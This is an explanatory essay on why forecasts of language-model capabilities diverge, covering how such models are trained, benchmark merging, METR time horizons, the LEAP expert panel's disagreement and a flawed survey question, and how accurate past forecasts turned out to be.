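# Why forecasts of what language models will be able to do differ so widely

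## What is being forecast when people predict the next model?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text one fragment at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and their developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) release new versions every few months. Governments, investors and employers act on guesses about what future versions will be able to do and when, and those guesses differ by years, sometimes decades.

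In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) concluded that forecasters disagree partly because they define what they are predicting differently. Language models largely drafted the review, and the human researchers checked it. Much of the disagreement remains even after accounting for definitions, and people with similar training, in the same organisation, looking at the same data, still come to very different conclusions.

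### How developers make a language model

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they feed the model an enormous quantity of text and train it to predict each next fragment. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, so that the right fragments become a little more likely. The model picks up a fair amount of grammar and chemistry without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict the text. Researchers track progress with pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. More text, a larger model and more compute (the computing work, or the hardware that does it) all tend to lower the loss. Models with a lower loss have generally been more able, but it is hard to tell from the loss alone what they will be able to do.

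A freshly pretrained model is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions or sticking with a problem. Reinforcement learning, a further round of training, improves both. The model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is easiest where a computer can do the scoring. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Much of the disagreement among forecasters is about whether skill at tasks that are easy to check carries over to tasks that are hard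 to check.

Developers can also use compute after training, each time the model answers. The model writes out long intermediate working, trying and dropping approaches before it replies. Companies added this "reasoning" feature in late 2024, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that capability scores have climbed faster since then. A single trained model can therefore have several levels of ability, depending on how much working its user is willing to pay for.

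Better software around a model can also improve its results, even when the model's parameters have not changed. This software, called a scaffold, lets the model run code, search the web or click through a screen, feeds the results back to it, and repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. People call the model and scaffold together an agent. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks before it tests a new model, and fixes failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability, according to its own *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. So a forecast about "the next model" is a forecast about several kinds of engineering, and people outside the company can't easily tell which of them produced a given gain.

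### Four kinds of forecast

A prediction that the next model will be much better might be about its test scores, how long a task it can finish, whether it will reach a named threshold, or how it will affect the economy and work.

Forecasts of test scores are the easiest to settle. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so a forecast such as "90% on this benchmark by December" can be checked with little dispute. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates models. In late 2025, the paper ranked FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, among the most difficult benchmarks it covered. In 2026, OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 98% on it.

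The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to get round this by merging many benchmarks into one score per model. The method, which Ho and colleagues set out, gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores about 73%, and a model three units above scores about 95%, where further improvement barely shows. Models that have taken both an old, easy test and a new, hard one tie the two tests to a common scale. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. In their units GPT-4 (March 2023) came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65; the public index uses the same approach with rescaled numbers, which is why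 its scores now run above 170. The number has no meaning except by comparison with other models. It also squeezes many abilities into one, and the squeeze shows: several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

METR measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Task length is how long a skilled person needs. METR hires professionals to do most of its tasks, times them, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to human working time. The 50% time horizon is the working time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter.

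People often misread this measure. GPT-5's 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long GPT-5 worked. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Nor did GPT-5 have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that took a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and varied on the rest. The human times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project. The tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other areas can be very different. METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. Still, time horizon and the benchmark-merging method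 largely agree on which models are stronger. Ho and colleagues predicted the logarithm of a model's time horizon from its capability score with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

A threshold forecast predicts when AI will reach a given level of ability. The usual threshold is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people at most mental work, but much depends on the exact definition. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that a senior figure at OpenAI said on the release of GPT-6 Astra that AGI is here. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. That definition leaves out physical work, dealings with other people, and most actual jobs. Sarma and colleagues describe another, which compares a model with a well-educated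 adult across ten areas of cognition and gives GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%. Even seemingly small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. It is hard to see why such machines would take another 69 years to automate all labour, so the gap probably owes more to how respondents reacted to the questions than to any theory of automation.

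Forecasts of effects in the world, such as revenue, productivity or jobs, depend on customers, laws and habits as well as on models. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when products and workflows use it; and when it measurably changes an economy. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. AI's effects may well come faster, since software is distributed over the internet and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

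One person can also be right about a model's benchmark score and wrong about how well it does real work. Suppose someone predicted at the end of October 2026 that Anthropic's next release would set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index and do Epoch AI's own work as well as Epoch's employees do. The first part came true on 9 November, when Claude Fable 5.2 set a record with a score of 174. The second part was wrong. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave that model and five others real tasks from Epoch, and none met the standard for employees.

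### Where models stand in December 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch index, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), which gives the previous record as GPT-6 Astra's 169 and the October score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon as 166. GPT-6 Astra has nearly reached the maximum score on several tests designed to be very hard, including ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles on which it scored 99.9%. It does less well at operating a computer, and OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, at roughly 40 minutes a task. METR's newest measurements, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include far longer and more open-ended tasks than its old suite, which could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026),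 citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. Models do less well on tasks that require judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On Epoch's office tasks, which include graphic design and planning research, October's best models earned 65% of the marks, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The best model also depends on the type of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across eleven professional and technical fields but called it bad at software engineering.

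### How forecasters state a prediction, and who they are

A careful forecaster gives a range as well as a number. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI forecasting for years, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a median of 24 hours, meaning that Cotra thought the result equally likely to fall above or below that value. The 20th percentile was about 15 hours and the 80th about 40, so Cotra saw a 60% chance of a result between them and a 20% chance of one on either side. A group's median forecast is the middle one of its members' forecasts, so it doesn't show how much the members disagree or how uncertain each of them is.

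Measurements of existing models are also uncertain. Soon after Cotra's forecast, METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval contains Cotra's entire range of 15 to 40 hours.

AI researchers are surveyed most often, sometimes thousands at a time. They know the technology firsthand, but like everyone else they have no track record of forecasting AGI, and their answers change with the wording of the question. Company leaders see unreleased models and internal results before anyone else does, but they also sell the product and raise money on its prospects. Sarma and colleagues note that some of these leaders expect AGI within one to four years.

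Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. They have shown their skill on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and it may not carry over to unprecedented events. In one tournament on existential risk, for example, superforecasters and subject experts spent months in structured debate and still disagreed substantially about AI. Online platforms such as Metaculus pool and score forecasts from anyone who wants to take part.

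Independent forecasting groups include Epoch AI, METR and the AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. These groups build most of the measures and models that others argue over. Their independence is a matter of degree. Google DeepMind funded the work of Ho and colleagues and employs two of the five authors, and Cotra has since joined METR, whose measurements will settle the forecast. The public's views enter these debates through opinion polls. Most respondents know AI from using it or from the news, and few have had a forecast scored, but their expectations influence how they vote and what they train for.

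## How far apart are the forecasts?

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to measure the disagreement. About once a month it sends the same people five or six questions about AI, and plans to continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and the first three surveys. By the end of the third, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public had taken part.

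The experts are the kind of people a government would consult: 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers, mostly from think tanks. Those who took part differed somewhat from those LEAP invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the main results hardly changed. Reweighting can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as how excited people are about AI. Still, the panel takes the job seriously. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, and LEAP pays prizes for accuracy.

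For questions about a quantity, LEAP forecasters usually give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. For yes-or-no events, they give a single probability. The scoring rule for percentiles rewards honest answers. For the 25th percentile, it penalizes each point of overestimate three times as heavily as each point of underestimate, so forecasters score best by naming a value they think the outcome has a 75% chance of exceeding.

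### Splitting the spread in two

Forecasts spread out partly because each forecaster is unsure and partly because forecasters disagree with each other. A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, separates the two. Pick a forecaster I at random, then draw an outcome X from that person's forecast. The variance of X is

Var(X) = E[Var(X | I)] + Var(E[X | I]).

The first term, within-forecaster uncertainty, is the average variance of the individual forecasters' distributions. The second, between-forecaster disagreement, is the variance of the forecasters' mean forecasts.

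Suppose two people are forecasting a model's score on a benchmark. One expects 40% and the other 80%, each with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their individual uncertainty contributes 20² = 400 to the variance of the combined forecast. Their disagreement contributes another 400, because their means lie 20 points either side of 60%. The total variance is 800, a standard deviation of about 28 points, and half of it comes from disagreement. If the two talked it over and came to expect 50% and 70%, without becoming any surer, disagreement would contribute only 100, a fifth of the new total of 500.

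Across all questions with percentile forecasts, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variance and experts' own uncertainty for 49%. So an official who trusted one expert and ignored the rest would, on average, still face about half the variance.

To calculate this split, LEAP needs a mean and a variance for each forecaster, but it has only three percentiles. According to an appendix to the paper, LEAP therefore fits a curve to each person's three numbers. It uses a beta distribution if the outcome has both a floor and a ceiling, as percentages do, and a gamma distribution if it has only one, as spending does. It then mixes the curves in proportion to the forecasters' survey weights and applies the formula to the mixture.

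The data support attributing about half the variance to forecasters' own uncertainty and half to disagreement between them, but nothing more precise. Variance depends heavily on the tails, and LEAP has no answers below the 25th percentile or above the 75th, where half of each forecaster's probability lies. If the two benchmark forecasters' curves are normal, their quartiles lie about 13.5 points either side of the mean. A Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails, can have the same median and quartiles but a standard deviation of 27.5 points. Using it instead would raise the within-forecaster share from 50% to 65% without changing either person's answers. The problem is milder for real percentages, which can't go below 0 or above 100, than for open-ended quantities such as investment. Murphy and colleagues themselves warn that the results may be less reliable in the tails.

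The mixture is also a poor forecast. As Murphy and colleagues point out, earlier research found that mixing well-calibrated forecasts this way produces a badly calibrated one. The mixture is useful for describing how widely opinions vary.

### How wide the ranges are

Answers to one LEAP question show both kinds of spread without any fitted curves. LEAP asked experts what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and the median expert said 18%. A quarter of experts gave a median of 9% or less, and a quarter gave 30% or more. Experts' own ranges were about as wide, with a median answer of 9% for the 25th percentile and 28% for the 75th.

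Experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with each other both grow as the date gets further away, but disagreement grows faster. For 2025, which was only a few months away, the mixture for work hours had a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and disagreement accounted for 35% of the variance. For 2030, the standard deviation was 22 points, and disagreement accounted for 47% of the variance. As standard deviations, disagreement rose from about 3 points to about 15, while experts' own uncertainty rose from about 5 to about 16.

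They were further apart on mathematics. LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems at the time. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts took the survey in August and September 2025. Their median was 60%, but a quarter put the chance below 30% and another quarter above 81%. Converted to odds, the upper quartile was about ten times the lower. The 49–51 split doesn't include questions like this one, because a single probability already contains all of a person's uncertainty.

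Forecasters also disagreed about a narrow, well-defined test. In late 2025, LEAP asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to score 33% by the end of 2030, while a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

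Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between four groups of experts, including economists and people who build AI. Few of these differences were statistically significant. Superforecasters mostly agreed with experts, though they expected slightly less progress. The public differed more. On 68 forecasts where it was clear whether a higher or lower answer meant more progress, the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of cases and more in 21%. Even this gap is small compared with the spread within each group. Leaving ties aside, a randomly chosen expert would expect more progress than a randomly chosen member of the public only about 58% of the time.

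Most of the disagreement is between individuals, including those with the same job and the same evidence. One expert called the rapid progress scenario "unhinged". Another saw nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT came out to justify expecting rapid progress over the next five. A third called the progress over much the same period immense and thought that highly autonomous systems could follow.

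Forecasters don't seem to change their minds much, either. In its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, LEAP repeated a question about how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. Forecasters assigned probabilities to levels on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average expert who answered both times moved up by only 0.2 of a level in nine months, and that about three-quarters of participants finished within one level of where they started.

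The same survey asked about METR's 80% time horizon. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were almost the same, at 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR had already measured a model at just over 3 hours before the survey closed. LEAP also asked when the horizon would reach eight hours, and the medians were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

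The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. They expected the increase from 1.5 hours to 3.4, a little more than one doubling, within about eight months. The increase from 3.4 hours to 8 is about the same number of doublings, yet they thought it might well take until 2030. Either they expected a sharp slowdown, or many of them answered the two questions without comparing them.

### When will AGI arrive, and what would count?

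The eighth survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's central date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their central date was 2047.

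The 2050 date is conditional on the panel agreeing this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't. Including that chance lowers the probability of AGI by 2039 from 25% to about 20%, and moves the date by which AGI has an even chance from 2050 to the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians of two questions don't combine exactly. The range from 2039 to 2065 describes how unsure a typical expert is, whereas the range from 30% to 81% on the Millennium Prize question describes how far apart experts are.

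Company leaders have given much earlier dates, but they were talking about different things. The AI researchers' 2023 answers of 2047 and 2116, mentioned above, were also answers to different questions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked one group of researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (2047), and another group when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation (2116). Murphy and colleagues collected the leaders' statements below.

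| Who, and when | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2116 |
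| Elon Musk (xAI), December 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | "AGI" | During President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), August 2025 | AI with all human cognitive capabilities | In five to ten years, so 2030 to 2035 |

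Murphy and colleagues sum up the leaders' predictions as 2026 to 2029, but Hassabis's range starts after 2029. Even his range is much earlier than the panel's forecast, and the other three leaders' predictions are earlier than the panel's by two decades or more. The leaders mostly gave a date or a short range without probabilities, so it is hard to tell how confident they were. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged that over the previous 18 months company leaders had been a little too optimistic and superforecasters much too cautious.

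The definitions differ in at least four ways: whose performance the machine has to beat, whether physical work counts, how much the machine may cost, and whether it has to be on sale or merely possible to build. They can vary slightly even within one organisation. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's post describes AGI as beating top human performance on most non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

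Different definitions can't explain the whole gap, though. LEAP's AGI doesn't have to do physical work and is allowed to cost five times as much as a person. The researchers' machines had to do every task more cheaply than people. LEAP's target is easier on both counts, so its date should be earlier. Yet the LEAP experts gave a date three years later than the researchers did, even though they answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress. LEAP also requires that the system be on sale and that most of the panel agree, which would add some delay. The rest of the gap must come from who answered and how the question was asked.

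The leaders and the panel were also far apart on jobs, a question that doesn't depend on how AGI is defined. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The median LEAP expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% from the start of 2025 to the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued.

### A percentage that was not a probability

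One of LEAP's headline results was wrong as first published. The first survey described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI can write a prize-winning novel and compress years of research into weeks or days. In the "slow" one, it is a capable assistant. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Murphy and colleagues reported the average expert's answers, 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, as the chances of the scenarios themselves.

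Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, pointed out that a forecast of vote share is not a probability. If a pollster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 90%. Similarly, a panellist who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" would answer 30%, and so would one who is 99% sure.

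titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through what one person with one set of beliefs should answer to three versions of the question. Take an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. Asked for that probability, the expert says 23%.

The expert might think there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. With a 23% chance of rapid progress, the overall probability that "rapid" will be the most common choice is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

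In the final case, the expert predicts what share of panellists will choose "rapid", as LEAP asked. With figures close to titotal's, the expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect 85% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. LEAP penalises the square of the error, so the best answer is the weighted average, 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. If LEAP penalised the plain size of the error, the best answer would be 20%.

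Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a survey, especially when the scenario descriptions run to several pages. titotal reports that at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The 23% can't be converted back into a probability, because nobody knows how many panellists were answering each question.

Within a few weeks, the institute corrected the paper to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say "rapid". It also defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, which would make a direct question about the future impossible to score, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. That is a good reason to include a question about the panel's votes, but it seems better to do as titotal suggests and ask for the probability directly, with a second question that LEAP can score. The error affected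 one question out of 18, and LEAP's other results don't depend on it, but people were likely to quote that question because it was one of the few about AI progress as a whole. The later question about AGI also relies on the panel's verdict, but it avoids the mistake by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

The correction doesn't address another of Bouchard's objections, that even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. No scenario had less progress, so panellists may have taken this one as the minimum and raised all their answers. Connacher Murphy replied under Bouchard's post that "best match" also covers anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Finding out who is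 right would require giving some panellists a different set of scenarios and comparing the answers.

### How much wording can move a date

Grace and colleagues tested whether the wording of a question changes AI researchers' forecasts. They gave some researchers three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. They gave the others three time spans, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probability at each. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group's answers implied an even chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. Someone with settled beliefs would give consistent answers to both versions. Researchers were assigned a version at random, so the wording must have caused the difference. Giving people the years also led to later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

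That effect is larger than the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT in that interval, and the researchers' combined date moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. A three-year gap between two surveys, or between LEAP's experts and its superforecasters, is therefore too small to mean much.

The 69-year gap between "every task" and "every occupation" is harder to explain, because the two questions differed in more than that one phrase. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, researchers had to date the automation of four particular jobs, including surgeon, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job first may well make full automation seem further away. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the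 cause, but the gap also appeared in 2016, when it was 75 years, and in 2022, when it was 104.

Wording can matter even more when the probabilities are tiny. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the risk of human extinction by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with the odds of events such as a lightning strike for comparison, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Murphy objected that this is better evidence that very small probabilities are hard to measure than that wording matters in general. That seems fair, and the second version also changed both the format and the examples. Most of LEAP's questions are about more likely events, but examples can influence those answers too. Before asking about work hours, LEAP told panellists that AI was assisting about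 2% of those hours. The study behind that figure later raised its estimate to about 4%, and nobody knows what the panel would have predicted for 2030 if it had been given the higher figure.

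## Whose forecasts have come closest so far?

Most of the AI forecasts whose dates have passed were about benchmark scores, which are easy to check. Forecasters have usually underestimated progress on these benchmarks. Some of the people who predicted the scores best were badly wrong about revenue or public opinion.

### Early contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks included MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and MATH, a set of problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. When the contest opened, the best model solved 6.9% of MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On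 MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that the forecasters had given scores that high very little probability.

Bad luck explains some of the forecasters' error on MATH. Ajeya Cotra's *Language models surprised us* (2023) notes that the record-setting model, Minerva, appeared one day before the deadline, and that the best published score until then was about 7%. If the contest had closed two days earlier, the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could give. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record that faced no such limit. Minerva's score in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

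The contest's other two benchmarks tested computer vision. Models did somewhat better than forecast at recognising actions in videos and somewhat worse at classifying images altered to cause errors.

Steinhardt then personally forecast the June 2023 scores and did much better. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result of 86.4% at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU for the second year running. Steinhardt had published a list of specific improvements that might raise the scores, expecting only some of them to happen, but most did. The list left out the obvious improvement of training new models on more data.

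The 2022 tournament on existential risk allows a comparison between superforecasters and subject experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters in the tournament had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across that result and the scores on MATH, MMLU and a reading test, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

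How much better the experts did depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score, a common penalty, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1. On the Olympiad, superforecasters would score (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and experts (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84. Both groups were very wrong by this rule, since a forecast of 50% would score 0.25. A logarithmic rule, which compares probabilities by their ratio, would favor the experts much more, because they put the chance nearly four times as high.

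Across all 38 resolved questions, including those on nuclear weapons and climate technology, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group. They weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the rule either.

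Surveys of AI researchers have an odder record, with more one-sided errors in the later survey than in the earlier one. In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, checked the median dates in 2023 and counted six that were too early and six that were too late, about the balance one would hope for. When Grace put the same questions to a mostly new group in 2022, all nine of the milestones that Alexander judged complete came sooner than the researchers expected. Some had already happened when they answered. ChatGPT reached five of the nine at about the same time, three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

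Alexander suspects that many researchers answer with whatever number of years sounds reasonable. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date became three years later. If the researchers had been predicting fixed dates, they would have changed them only in response to news, and most of the news in those years was of faster progress. "About six years away" was a good answer for many of the milestones in 2016, but no longer in 2022.

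### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, opened a survey about what would happen by the end of 2025, and 421 people responded. Epoch AI later compared their answers with the results. The last column of the table uses only the respondents who gave a range as well as a central forecast, between 111 and 149 for each question. They meant each range to have an 80% chance of containing the result, so about 80% of the ranges should have contained it.

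| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems, where 1 is an expert's score | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real problems in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: tasks from professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
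| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

These are good forecasts on the whole, and much better than Hypermind's in 2021. On most of the benchmarks the ranges were about as wide as they should have been. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing, so the 86% may be out of date.)

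The forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, though. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made after it was about 10% too high. The near-perfect forecast of 40% came from combining the two groups. The 24% was also high, because it came from OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI, whose tests determined the eventual result, measured no more than about 19% for o3.

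On Cybench, some respondents thought the tasks were very hard and didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because skill at breaking into computers would bring unwelcome attention, but the companies did publish them.

The revenue forecast was the least accurate, partly because its starting value was out of date. The $4.7 billion relied on an August figure for OpenAI, and by the end of 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic together were already earning about $6.4 billion a year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, which is still far too low, because revenue grew nearly fivefold.

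The survey also covered the danger ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. Respondents thought it more likely than not that the ratings for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously would rise from low to medium, and both did. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise to high, and it did. Events with a 30% chance often happen, so the forecast itself wasn't much of a mistake, but the reasoning behind it was weak. Many respondents argued that models couldn't invent truly new threats, but OpenAI's definition of high risk also covered giving real help to people with basic training, which models had become able to do.

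Most respondents found the survey through the AI Digest's posts on X or its newsletter. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 there would be machines that beat people at every task, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. So the survey is evidence about people who follow AI closely and expect it to move fast. It is only weak evidence about AI researchers in general, who expected those machines much later. The revenue result is more striking given who responded, because few groups could have been readier to believe in rapid growth.

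Cotra finished third, and then underestimated progress in 2026.

### Forecasts from the LEAP panel

LEAP's forecasts mostly look further ahead. Its median expert expected the best model to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, but Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers and joined the panel in August 2025, reports that one had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd himself had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025. The AI Digest's respondents had correctly forecast that score about eight months before Todd made his forecast, so the information needed to do better was available.

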